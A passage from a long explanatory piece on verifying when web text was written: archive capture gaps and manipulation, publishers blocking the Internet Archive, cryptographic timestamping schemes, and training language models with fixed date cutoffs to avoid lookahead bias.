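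A developer who built a backtest from copies archived after the requested date would let in the hindsight that the archive was supposed to keep out. Using the last copy archived on or before that date avoids the problem, although that copy may be months old.

### Two captures around an edit

The April and December copies show that the blogger changed the number, but not whether this happened before or after the merger. To prove that the blogger raised the forecast after learning the outcome, somebody would need a copy that still showed 30% after the merger closed on 4 November. The blogger edited the page on 10 November, so the archive would have to save a copy in the six days between the merger and the edit. An archive that visits every 30 days has a 20% chance of doing so, and one that visits weekly has about an 86% chance.

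Web archives cannot show edits made before a page was first captured. For example, they would not show any edits Dominic Cummings made to his post in the weeks before its earliest archived copy.

A capture also records only what the server sent to the crawler. Some sites vary their pages by country or subscription, or test different headlines on different visitors. If a paragraph is missing from an old copy, the owner may have added it later, or the crawler may have received a shorter page than other visitors. Several old copies without the paragraph would make the second explanation less likely, especially if they came from different archives.

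### Replayed pages with parts from different times

An archive may capture a page's images weeks before or after its text. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, by Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, describes a local weather page that the Wayback Machine captured on 9 December 2004. The page used 128 other files. The archive had captured one of them, an advertising image, almost two months earlier, and had no copy of another. A reader who sees only the main file's date would assume that everything on the page comes from 9 December.

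The researchers sort each file by whether it existed in its archived form when the archive captured the main page. The five categories are definitely, possibly, probably not, definitely not, and too little information to judge.

A reliable Last-Modified date from the server can settle whether an archived image looked the same on an earlier date. Suppose the archive captured an image in January 2005, and we want to know whether it looked the same on 9 December 2004. It did if the Last-Modified date was in November 2004, but not if the date was 20 December.

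In a later paper, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), the same three researchers measured how common the problem is. At most 17.9% of the archived pages they examined were both complete and consistent in time.

This matters a great deal to someone who wants to use a screenshot as evidence, but less for the wording of an article, which is usually in the main file and was therefore captured on the date shown. Some pages, however, load part of their text separately, such as comments, live prices or lists of related articles. In the tests of date-filtered search, one list of related articles revealed a later missile launch. Developers can avoid most of these errors by extracting text from the stored main file instead of the replayed page.

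### Live content in old captures

A replayed page can also contain material from the present. Some scripts build a file's address only when they run in the reader's browser, and the archive may fail to rewrite it. The browser then fetches the file from the live web, so a page captured in 2012 could display today's advertisement or headline.

Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed in *Rewriting History: Changing the Archived Web from the Present* (2017) that an attacker could change what a reader saw on an archived page without breaking into the archive. For example, if the page requested a live file from an expired domain, an attacker could buy the domain and choose what the file contained. If the archive had never captured a file the page needed, an attacker who controlled the file's address could publish something there and have the archive capture it. The new file could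 then appear in the old page because it was the closest copy available.

The Wayback Machine now tells browsers to refuse most files from outside the archive, which largely prevents the first kind of attack. The second is harder to prevent because archives also use the closest available copy to fill gaps that no attacker caused. Neither attack alters the stored main file, and the Wayback Machine lets readers see when it captured each part of a page. A careful investigator can therefore usually detect the manipulation, but a casual reader would probably miss it.

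### Gaps in the record

Coverage varies widely between sites. The Wayback Machine has more than 250,000 articles from the online magazine Salon, which announced its closure in November 2026, according to Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism*. Most Financial Times stories are behind a paywall that also blocks the archive's crawler. Usually only the free ones reach the Wayback Machine, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

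The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from the previous decade had disappeared. A later analysis described on the Internet Archive's help site found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of those vanished pages. Pages still online may be better covered, but even a preserved page may have only one copy, and proving that a page was edited requires at least two copies.

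Archives can also stop showing copies they already have. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, looking up the Des Moines Register in the Wayback Machine brings up a message that the address "has been excluded". The message does not show whether the archive deleted its copies or only hid them. The article adds that the archive has always been willing to remove material when owners object. This helps people with a good reason to want a page forgotten, but it also means that an owner who makes stealth edits may be able to have the evidence removed.

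### Publishers that limit the Internet Archive

More of these gaps are now deliberate. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication that covers the news business, reported that several large publishers, including The Guardian, The New York Times and the Financial Times, were blocking or limiting the Internet Archive (*The Weekly Wrap*, 2026). Four months later, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 382 news sites that were trying to block at least one of the archive's crawlers, up from 241 in January. Of these, 342 were local outlets, and 93% were in the United States. Many belong to large chains such as USA Today Co., formerly Gannett.

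The increase is real but probably smaller than the gap in these totals. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their search and checked some sites by hand, so some of the newly counted sites may already have been blocking crawlers in January.

The count also measures attempts to block the archive, which may not succeed. Deck and Tameez read each site's robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told them that the Wayback Machine does not use one of the crawlers on their list. The archive also announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey these files. But Heise's *Fighting AI training* reports that the archive appears to respect the recent blocks, including those at El País and Le Monde. The New York Times doesn't rely on the file alone and told Nieman Lab that it was "hard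 blocking" the crawlers.

The publishers' main concern is that AI companies could get their articles from the archive without paying. The Guardian found in its access logs that the Internet Archive's crawler visited frequently. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs, was most worried about the archive's API, an interface that lets software request data in bulk, and called the Wayback Machine "less risky". The Guardian still had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's address search, but its home pages and topic pages remain.

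Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, argues that the archive would supply smaller AI developers as well as the big companies. The Baltimore Banner gave a different reason, that chatbots might cite its work improperly (Hackaday, 2026).

Graham answers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that its staff limit and monitor heavy use. He warns that if libraries cannot copy news sites, "history becomes easier to rewrite". The archive's terms allow its use only for scholarship and research. The archive is also helping to train newsrooms to preserve their own work and aims to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*.

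No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. Publishers' fear of this isn't unreasonable, since they might have no way of finding out if the requests would go to the archive's servers instead of their own. But the benefit of blocking the archive is uncertain, because a company that ignores robots.txt can still try to copy the articles from the publisher's site. Blocking more clearly harms the public record, because The Guardian and The New York Times often change articles after publication, and outsiders will now have fewer copies to check those changes against.

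The blocks can also benefit publishers in a way unrelated to AI, by making it harder to compare old and new versions of a page. The New York Times added a crawler formerly associated with the archive to its robots.txt in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Intercept (2023) notes that comparisons of archived versions had sometimes embarrassed the Times. This does not show that avoiding embarrassment was the motive in 2021 or is the motive now.

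An embargo might satisfy both sides. The archive could copy articles as they appear but keep the copies closed for several years. This would preserve the early versions as evidence without giving AI companies a free supply of recent news, though readers would have to wait to check a suspicious edit.

### Sites that keep their own history

Some sites store every version of their pages, so a reader doesn't need a crawler to have visited at the right time. How reliable the version dates are depends on who sets them. The table compares Wikipedia, arXiv (a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them) and public code repositories that use the program Git.

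| Source | Date that the service records | Dates that an author can choose | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | When it saved each revision | Any date in the article's text | Administrators can hide a revision or delete an article |
| arXiv | When it received each version | The date printed on the paper | Little, since earlier versions normally stay public even if the author withdraws the paper |
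| Git repository | When each upload arrived, if the hosting site keeps a record | Both dates stored with each change | The owner can replace the history or delete the repository |

The timestamps in Wikipedia's revision log are close to what database researchers call transaction time. An editor can write anything in an article but cannot choose the timestamp the server gives the edit.

Old revisions of Wikipedia articles do not always look as they did at the time. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) examines the software behind Wikipedia and finds that old revisions load the current versions of their images. If an editor has updated a chart since 2010, a reader who opens the 2010 revision may see later data. The software also keeps earlier versions of images, so it could in principle show the right ones.

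arXiv keeps the first version of a paper available alongside later ones. The first version is good evidence of what a researcher had written by a given day, and much better evidence than the date printed on the paper. Some submitted files insert the current date automatically, so the printed date can change when arXiv regenerates the paper.

A dataset can still lose this advantage if it combines the date of the first version with the text of the latest. A paper first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021 would then be dated 2019 but could include information from up to two years later.

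Git records two dates for each saved change, one for when the author wrote it and one for when somebody added it to the project. Both normally come from the user's own computer, so the user can set them to an earlier day. A date of 3 March on a forecast in a Git repository therefore proves no more than the date on the blogger's page, unless the hosting site or another person recorded when the forecast arrived.

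Git makes it hard to alter old entries unnoticed. It identifies each entry by a hash that also depends on the entries before it, so altering an old one changes the identifier of every later one. Someone with an earlier copy of the repository would see the difference, but someone with only the new copy would not.

### When the archive itself changes a page

Fortune (2026) describes a third party's copy of an article as "more incorruptible" than the publisher's own. That is usually a fair assumption because an archive has no stake in most of the pages it copies. But in February 2026, English Wikipedia editors concluded that archive.today's operators had altered some of its captures.

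Archive.today saves web pages on request, and Wikipedia editors had used it widely to preserve their sources. The site got into a feud with Jani Patokallio, a blogger who had written about it. The editors found that archive.today was using its visitors' computers to flood Patokallio's blog with traffic. On 7 February they opened a discussion about whether to keep linking to the site.

On 18 February, evidence emerged that somebody had replaced an alias with Patokallio's name in archived copies of another person's blog post. Tom's Hardware reports that the archive's maintainers made the changes to fuel the feud.

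Two days later, the editors agreed to stop using archive.today and remove the existing links. Hills reports in *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links* that about 400,000 pages contained more than 695,000 of these links. More than 200 editors had taken part in the discussion, according to The Signpost (2026). Their decision covers only the English edition, and a ban across all of Wikipedia's languages would need a separate discussion.

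The known alterations were few and concerned a single dispute, and the archive appears to have later restored the original text in at least one of the captures. The other captures may well be accurate. But an altered capture keeps its old capture date and looks like any other, so a reader can check a capture only against a separate copy of the original page. Many of the linked pages probably have no other copy. The editors also objected strongly to sending readers to a site that misused their computers.

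The case also weakens much of the evidence about edited pages, which relies on capture dates because a page's owner cannot change them. The archive's operator can change both the date and the text, so an outsider who looks only at that archive has to trust the operator. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* points out that the same is true of a page that somebody saves on their own computer.

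The Internet Archive has a reputation to lose, and courts and journalists have used its copies for years. Those are good reasons to trust it more than an anonymous operator, but they don't let anyone verify a particular capture. A second archive provides a check if it fetched the page from the original site. Someone who wanted to fake the blogger's 30% forecast would then have to alter the records of two organizations.

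Saving one archive's copy in another is weaker evidence. If the Wayback Machine had captured a page on archive.today, the capture would show what archive.today displayed that day, which could expose a later alteration. It would not show that archive.today had copied the original page accurately. Many pages have no second copy. For those, the only way to avoid trusting the archive is to store a hash of the capture in a record that the archive's operator does not control.

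## How cryptographic timestamps fix a document in time

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) showed how to date a file without trusting whoever stores it. The owner computes the file's hash and has a service enter it in a sequence that nobody can rewrite. Anyone with the file can then compute the hash again and compare it with the entry. If the two match, the file existed by the time of the entry and has not changed since. If the blogger had done this on 3 March 2024, only the 30% version of the forecast, not the 80% version, would match the entry.

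### Linking each entry to the next

The paper starts with a simpler idea, a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Such a service would need a lot of storage, could read its clients' confidential documents and might lose or damage the files. Haber and Stornetta avoid these problems by having the client send only a hash. The service adds the time and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The client keeps the signed result, called a certificate, and the service doesn't have to store anything.

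A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, each certificate also contains details from the previous one, including a hash that depends on all the earlier links. The service then tells each client who made the next request.

Suppose the blogger bribes the service in November for a certificate dated 3 March. Other clients already hold the certificates that the service issued that day, and none of them contains the hash of the 80% forecast. The service cannot give a certificate a future date either, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that have not arrived. The service could still invent a chain of clients long enough that a sceptic gives up checking.

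Another scheme in the same paper needs no central service. The document's hash determines which other users must sign it and add the time, so a forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If half of all users were corrupt and the scheme required 40 signatures, the forger would have to try about a trillion versions of the document on average.

The company Surety has run a chain of hashes since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts. Its article *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash printed in The New York Times. The newspaper can change an online article at any time, but nobody can quietly alter the printed copies in hundreds of libraries. Anyone who rewrote the chain would get a hash that didn't match the printed one.

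### A hash tree with four documents

No newspaper would print a hash for every document. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) solves this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose four people want to timestamp documents A, B, C and D, and C is the blogger's forecast.

1. Each person computes the hash of their own document. Call these hashes a, b, c and d.
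2. The service joins a and b and hashes the result to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them to get a single value, the root.
4. It publishes the root.

To prove later that C was in the tree, the blogger needs the document and two hashes:

| Value the blogger keeps | How a checker uses it |
|---|---|
| Document C | Hash it to get c |
| d | Put it after c and hash the pair to get cd |
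| ab | Put it before cd and hash the pair to get the root |

The checker then compares the result with the published root. If the blogger has changed 30% to 80%, c and cd are different, so the result doesn't match the published root. The blogger never needs to see documents A, B or D.

A proof for one of N documents needs log₂ N hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to each proof. A proof needs 10 hashes for 1,024 documents and 30 for 750 million.

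### Signing authorities, public logs and Bitcoin

The most common kind of service today is a signing authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard for these. The authority receives a hash, adds the time from a reliable clock and returns a signed token. It does not link its tokens together, so users have to trust it not to backdate them. They also have to trust it to keep its secret key secure. If somebody steals the key, no token signed with it is reliable, because the thief could have made it. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as a safeguard.

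Public logs reduce this reliance on one organization. The operator adds every entry to a growing hash tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Outsiders check that each new tree contains all of the previous one, so the operator cannot remove old entries or insert new ones among them. The operator could show different trees to different people, so outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive. The best-known examples are the Certificate Transparency logs, which record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

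OpenTimestamps, a free service created by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, puts the root of a hash tree in a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin stores transactions in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. To change an old block, an attacker would have to redo the computation behind it and every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. In 2017, Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* estimated that redoing one day's computation would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in energy, even without competition from other miners.

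The service combines all the hashes that arrive within one second into a tree and gives each user a provisional proof. A few hours later, once the tree's root is in a Bitcoin block, the user can download the full proof. Although the servers can go offline, they can't fake a timestamp.

| Service | Whom or what users must trust | Cost to users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing authority | The authority's honesty, clock and key security | Free from some authorities | Usually a second or better |
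| Public log | The operator's clock, and outsiders who compare the published roots | Often free, but many logs accept only certain kinds of entry | As good as the operator's clock, though outsiders can confirm only the interval between two roots |
| OpenTimestamps | That nobody can rewrite Bitcoin's history | Free, because many users share one transaction | Very likely within two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |

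The precision for signing authorities comes from *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003), a baseline policy from the IETF, which sets internet standards, and the figures for OpenTimestamps come from Todd. A timestamp with a day's uncertainty is still precise enough to catch the blogger, who changed the forecast eight months after posting it. A signing authority would be better for proving that a forecast came before a match that kicked off an hour later.

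All three kinds are in use. Sigstore, a project for signing software, lists several public timestamp authorities and notes that anyone can run one. According to slides from SFSCON (2025), an Italian free software conference, dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps.

### Keeping old timestamps valid

Authorities replace their keys regularly, so Adams and colleagues recommend stamping old tokens again from time to time. FreeTSA's *Time Stamp Authority* reports that its ten-year-old certificate expired in March 2026. DigiCert's *RFC3161 compliant Time Stamp Authority (TSA) server* reports that the company replaced three timestamping certificates in September 2026 and that industry rules require new ones at least every 15 months.

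Every method also depends on the security of its hash function. In 2017, when SHA-1 was still widely used, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Someone who can do this could prepare two different forecasts with the same hash, timestamp one and later reveal the other. This does not by itself let anyone alter a document that somebody else has already timestamped, but it is a good reason to move to a stronger hash function before the old one weakens further.

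The 1991 paper proposed stamping the old certificate with a newer method. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. A new stamp on the certificate alone does not help if attackers can find another document with the same old hash, so the owner has to stamp the document and certificate together before anyone breaks the old method.

### Stamping the Internet Archive

In *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* (2017), Todd described a transaction that timestamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive. Todd confirmed the number in *Why OpenTimestamps does not "linearize" its transactions* (2022). One transaction was enough because each proof needs only about 30 hashes.

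The "(almost)" in the title is a large exception. According to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*, the timestamped files were books, films, songs, documents and software. They did not include the Wayback Machine's copies of web pages, which someone would need to expose a stealth edit.

The project hoped to add those copies later, but apparently never did. On the social network Mastodon, a user called verpcr asked about progress and mentioned that the page with the 2017 timestamps had been down for over five years. Todd answered that there had been no progress and the work needed the archive's cooperation. Todd believed some people there refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin, although the archive accepts donations in it.

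Losing that page matters because the root in Bitcoin is useless without the hashes that connect a file to it. Somebody with a book from the archive can compute its hash, but to show that it was in the tree they need either a saved proof or the full list of 750 million hashes. Bitcoin Magazine's claim that nobody can now alter the collection unnoticed therefore holds only for files whose proofs survive and that somebody checks.

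According to DSHR's Blog (2018), the Internet Archive records hashes of its web captures but does not combine them in hash trees, which the blog considers too expensive at the archive's scale. Storage should not be the main obstacle, since a complete tree of 32-byte hashes over a trillion captures would take up about 64 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Serving proofs to the public and keeping them available for decades would probably cost more.

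Web archives supply both a page and its capture date, as WS-DL's *Trusted Timestamping of Mementos* (2017) points out, so an independent timestamp would help. *Challenges in Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (2017), by Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, describes an archived page whose content changed. In August 2017, the page gave the level of carbon dioxide in the air as 406.31 parts per million. In October, it gave 270.31. A reader who first saw the page in October could not tell that the number had changed. An independent timestamp from August would prove that the 406.31 version existed by then, and the altered version would not match it.

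A cryptographic timestamp should cover the stored file, because the page replayed from it can vary between visits and any difference would change the hash.

### What a timestamp proves

A valid timestamp proves that a particular file existed by a particular time. Haber and Stornetta add that, in general, it is evidence only against backdating. The author may have written the text years before stamping it.

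A timestamp does not show who wrote a text, whether the text is true, or whether it was ever public. Anyone can stamp a file copied from somebody else. In a blog post that Digital Journal quotes, Todd points out that someone who knew in 2008 of Bitcoin's coming release could have forged papers about it with real timestamps. In announcing OpenTimestamps, Todd discusses a cryptocurrency whose supposedly two-year-old community might be fake. Valid timestamps from those two years would not settle the question, because the creators could have stamped material they never made public.

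Timestamps are more convincing when nobody could have known at the time which documents would matter. Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that stamps all its records every day. By the time a few turn out to be incriminating, it is too late to replace them. The company can stamp a single list of the day's hashes instead of each record, and the list also shows whether a record has since disappeared.

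For the same reason, it is better for archives to stamp everything they capture than for people to stamp one page during a dispute. Archive.today's operators had no reason to put Jani Patokallio's name in an old capture until they were feuding with him. If someone had routinely stamped their captures before then, the altered ones would have failed the check.

Individuals can also timestamp their own copies. Gwern recommends this in *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* to people investigating controversial subjects, who may later have to show that they did not alter what they downloaded. The timestamp proves that they have not changed the copy since stamping it, though a critic could still suspect them of changing it beforehand.

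### Proving that a file is not older than it seems

An author can show that a file was finished after a certain moment by including something that nobody could have predicted before then. Bitcoin's first block contains a headline from The Times of 3 January 2009, "Chancellor on brink of second bailout for banks". Whoever made the block could not have finished it before that headline existed. Todd has used this example to explain how timestamps work.

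The hash of a recent Bitcoin block also works well, because nobody can predict it and a new one appears about every ten minutes. Suppose the blogger copies a hash from the morning of 3 March into the forecast and stamps the file that evening. The file must have reached its final form that day, give or take a few hours for the error in Bitcoin's clock.

This dates the finished file but not every sentence in it. The blogger could have written the forecast in January and pasted in the hash in March. This doesn't matter in most disputes about foresight, because a forecast from January would be more impressive. An earliest date is more useful against people who pass off old material as new, for example by presenting a photograph from a previous war as current.

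### Sealed predictions

A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret until after the event can publish only its hash. An investor might do this to avoid moving the market. Once the forecaster reveals the text, anyone can check it against the hash. If the text is short, a reader might be able to guess it by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100. To prevent this, the forecaster should add a long random string to the text before hashing and later reveal both.

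The scheme has a serious loophole. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a cheat can write a list of predictions for each combination and stamp them all. After the tenth event, the cheat deletes the 1,023 wrong lists and reveals the correct one. If each event were as uncertain as a coin toss, an honest forecaster with a single list would have about a 0.1% chance of doing as well.

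The fraud takes almost no effort. All 1,024 lists fit in one hash tree, so a single root covers them, and the winning list can be proved with just ten hashes. Those hashes look random, so a reader cannot tell whether they came from strangers' documents or from the cheat's failed lists. The person who seemed to predict the World Cup final had to post the wrong guesses in public before deleting them, so followers could have noticed, but sealed predictions hide the wrong guesses from the start.

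A cheat who settles for less than a perfect score needs far fewer lists. Sealing all 32 combinations of answers for five of the events guarantees that one list has those five right. Guessing the other five at random brings the average score to 7.5 out of ten, which is high enough to look like skill but low enough to be believable.

Better timestamps cannot close the loophole, because all 1,024 are genuine. Todd similarly warns that timestamps on land ownership records can prove that a record existed, but not that the same person didn't also make a conflicting one.

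The remedy is to commit publicly to one complete list. Before the first event, the forecaster publishes the ten questions and a single hash of the answers under their own name, and promises to reveal the answers whatever happens. If the forecaster never reveals them, readers should count all ten as misses. Publishing 1,024 hashes to cover every combination of yes-or-no answers would not work, because readers would see all of them under the same name.

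One person could still enter under many names, so the arrangement works best when an organizer checks identities and accepts one entry per person. The organizer should also set the questions, since forecasters could otherwise enter only on subjects they find easy. If the forecasts don't need to be secret, it is simpler to publish them and timestamp the page, so that readers can see every prediction from the start.

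### Signed provenance records and web captures

A provenance record adds a signed statement of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Its records contain claims about a file's history, such as which camera took a photograph and which program edited it, along with a hash of the content. They can also include a timestamp from a signing authority. The signature identifies who is making the claims, which a bare timestamp does not, but the signer can still be mistaken or dishonest.

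Several camera makers and image generators attach C2PA records to their pictures, but the standard has made much less progress with text. Text rarely stays in one file. People copy paragraphs between pages, and developers extract articles from the surrounding code, so a record stored beside the article gets left behind. C2PA can also embed the record in the text itself as invisible characters. These can survive copying, but the software that cleans text for a training set may well remove them.

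If the blogger's software had signed and timestamped every version, the 80% forecast would have a November timestamp despite its claimed March date. But the blogger could remove the record, and few readers would be suspicious of a page without one as long as most pages don't have them.

Signed web captures let readers collect evidence without the publisher's help. One format, WACZ, packages the files from a web archive with their hashes, and whoever made the capture can sign and timestamp the package. The format handles text well because it keeps the server's original response. FreeTSA offers a simpler service that takes a screenshot of any web address and returns it as a timestamped PDF. FreeTSA suggests using the service for news stories that publishers have edited or deleted.

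Timestamping a web page is weakest at the moment of capture. The encryption on an ordinary website visit does not give the visitor a signed copy of the page to show others, and someone who signs their own capture could have altered it first. FreeTSA fetches the page itself when it takes a screenshot, so readers have to trust it for the content as well as the time.

### Pages that nobody stamped

Timestamps cannot recover the history of a page that nobody stamped or copied. Like a hash published with a dataset, a timestamp from December 2024 would match only the blogger's edited forecast. A careless reader might even take the valid timestamp as support for the 3 March date at the top of the page.

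An archive can timestamp its old captures now, but this does not confirm their capture dates. *Time-stamping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a file that the Internet Archive dates to 1987. If the archive signs that claim and stamps it in 2023, people will always be able to prove that the archive had made it by 2023. They will still have to trust the archive that the file dates from 1987.

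Stamping old captures would still be worthwhile, because it protects them from later tampering. Anyone faking a page from 2019 would need to have had the fake in the archive before the archive stamped its captures. A developer in 2030 could be sure that nobody had changed the captures since they were stamped in 2026, but the blogger's edit from 2024 would also have a valid timestamp.

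## Building training sets and models with a fixed date

To build a model with no information from after a chosen date, a developer can leave all later text out of its training data. This is more reliable than telling an ordinary model to ignore later information, but only if the developer knows when the text was written. Some researchers train a separate model for each cutoff. Others train one model on web crawls in chronological order, or mark each text with its date.

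### A separate model for each cutoff

*Time Machine GPT* (2024) presented an early series of models whose training data each end at a different date, so that each model should know nothing about later facts or changes in language. Finance researchers have developed the idea furthest. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues built small models with 124 million to 149 million parameters. They selected the training text by publication date, with 7 billion tokens from before 2000 and another 65 billion from 2000 to 2024.

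A later series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, can also follow instructions. The training data for one of its models ends in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later events for testing it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* says the time limits make these models weaker than ordinary ones and recommends them mainly for comparison. A researcher can run the same forecasting test on a dated model and an ordinary one of similar size, then use the difference in their results to estimate lookahead bias.

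Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and sorted the pages by crawl date. They acknowledge that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but sorting this way guarantees that no model is trained on a page crawled after its cutoff. They rounded the dates to the year, so the 2020 model's training data may include pages from December 2020. In their test, they therefore used the 2019 model for news from 2020.

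Models also need example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and a modern model that writes them can reintroduce later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write about 60,000 pairs for each year, based on documents from that year. It could use only words from the source document and a list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a script discarded every pair that broke this rule. The rule prevents the modern model from naming a later event, but not from picking out facts that seem important only in hindsight. Fischhoff's students similarly rated different facts as relevant once they knew how the war had ended.

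An early cutoff reduced these models' general ability only slightly. On seven standard tests, the 2013 DatedGPT model averaged 39.4 and the 2024 model 41.8, compared with 41.1 for SmolLM, an ordinary model of similar size. Without the test of following instructions, however, SmolLM leads the 2024 model by about 45 to 43. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, all of these small models score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

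To measure lookahead bias, the researchers asked models whether each of about 61,000 news headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and compared the answers with the next day's returns. When the previous year's model rated each headline, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.28 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.33. The 2024 model's ratings also helped predict returns where they differed from the older models' ratings, a highly significant result.

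Some of that advantage may come from ability rather than hindsight, since the 2024 model also did slightly better on the general tests. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely because every model had the same amount of training text, and because another series of dated models performed steadily from year to year after 2014.

That series comes from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The paper found that larger models substantially narrow the gap between dated and ordinary models, and that investment portfolios based on the dated models did nearly as well as those based on models that had seen the whole period.

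The main drawback is the computing needed to repeat the training. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that this approach needs heavy curation and a new model for each cutoff. One DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a common type of AI chip, so all twelve took about 24,000 hours. That is feasible for models this small, but few developers could train a leading model twelve times.

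*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate model on each period's text and, for a question dated 2018, combines only the models whose text ends by 2018. A developer can add a model for a new period without retraining the others, but each model learns from only part of the data.

Models with a fixed cutoff date also get worse at handling new text the further it is from that date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that this decline is gradual, and that models trained on older text have more trouble with newer text than models trained on newer text have with older text. A model from 2013 lacks both recent news and the newer topics and styles of web pages.

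### One model trained on crawls in order

A developer can get models with many different cutoff dates from a single training run by training on older crawls before newer ones and saving copies along the way. A copy saved just after the 2019 crawls has not been trained on any page captured in 2020.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this approach built from 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The largest runs trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 440 billion tokens, with 110 billion from the first month and about 2.9 billion in each later round.

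The model forgot much of the older material when it trained only on new pages. The researchers largely prevented this by using half of each month's training for pages from earlier months. Repeating these pages does not break the cutoff because they are older than that month's new pages. The resulting model predicted unseen web pages about as well as a series of seven models trained from scratch, roughly one every two years, and needed 2.6 times less computation than the whole series.

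Retraining still had a small advantage on 22 general tasks. The last model in the retrained series scored 50.6, while the model trained in order scored 50.1, even though it was trained on twice as much text. Repeating old pages helped with mathematics but hurt performance on fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch, a programming library from 2016, because many of the repeated pages were older than the library.

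Li and colleagues also avoided any data preparation step in which later months could affect earlier ones. They dropped a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from every month, so it might give higher scores to pages on subjects that became important later. DatedGPT does not meet this standard, since its developers used Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, to choose the source documents for its instruction data.

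*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether the order itself matters. It compared two models of 6 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The first was trained on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, at about 315 billion tokens per year, and the second on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order, as is usual. The shuffled model scored higher on general tests for the first half of training, but the ordered model had caught up by the end.

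The researchers then asked the models about facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The ordered model had more recent knowledge and matched facts to the right year more accurately. The shuffled model did best on older facts, possibly because those facts appear in more of the crawls. This fits the earlier finding that many models best match Wikipedia as it was several years before their reported cutoff.

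The comparison is slightly uneven. Fabre and colleagues tested the two models only on facts up to 2024, but only the ordered model was trained on pages crawled in 2025, which also mention events from 2024. A drawback of ordered training, according to a summary for general readers, is that the model forgets some older history in favour of recent information.

Both experiments order text by when a crawler copied it. If a crawler saved the blogger's page in April and again in December, the model would train on the 30% forecast first and the 80% forecast later. The final model would probably reproduce the second figure more reliably. A copy of the model saved between those two points in training would have been trained on only the first figure, so a developer who wants to preserve what people knew at the time should keep such copies.

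### Text marked with its date

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), by Dhingra and colleagues, introduced a method that takes less computation. The developer adds a date to each training text, for example by putting "year: 2018" in front of it. The model can then learn that a country had one leader in 2018 and another in 2021, even though the texts would contradict each other without dates.

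Marking dates also makes a model easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues updated a model trained with dates and matched the performance of retraining from scratch in one-thirtieth of the training steps, and the model stayed accurate about earlier years. Without dates, training only on new text tends to overwrite old information because the model cannot distinguish current statements from outdated ones.

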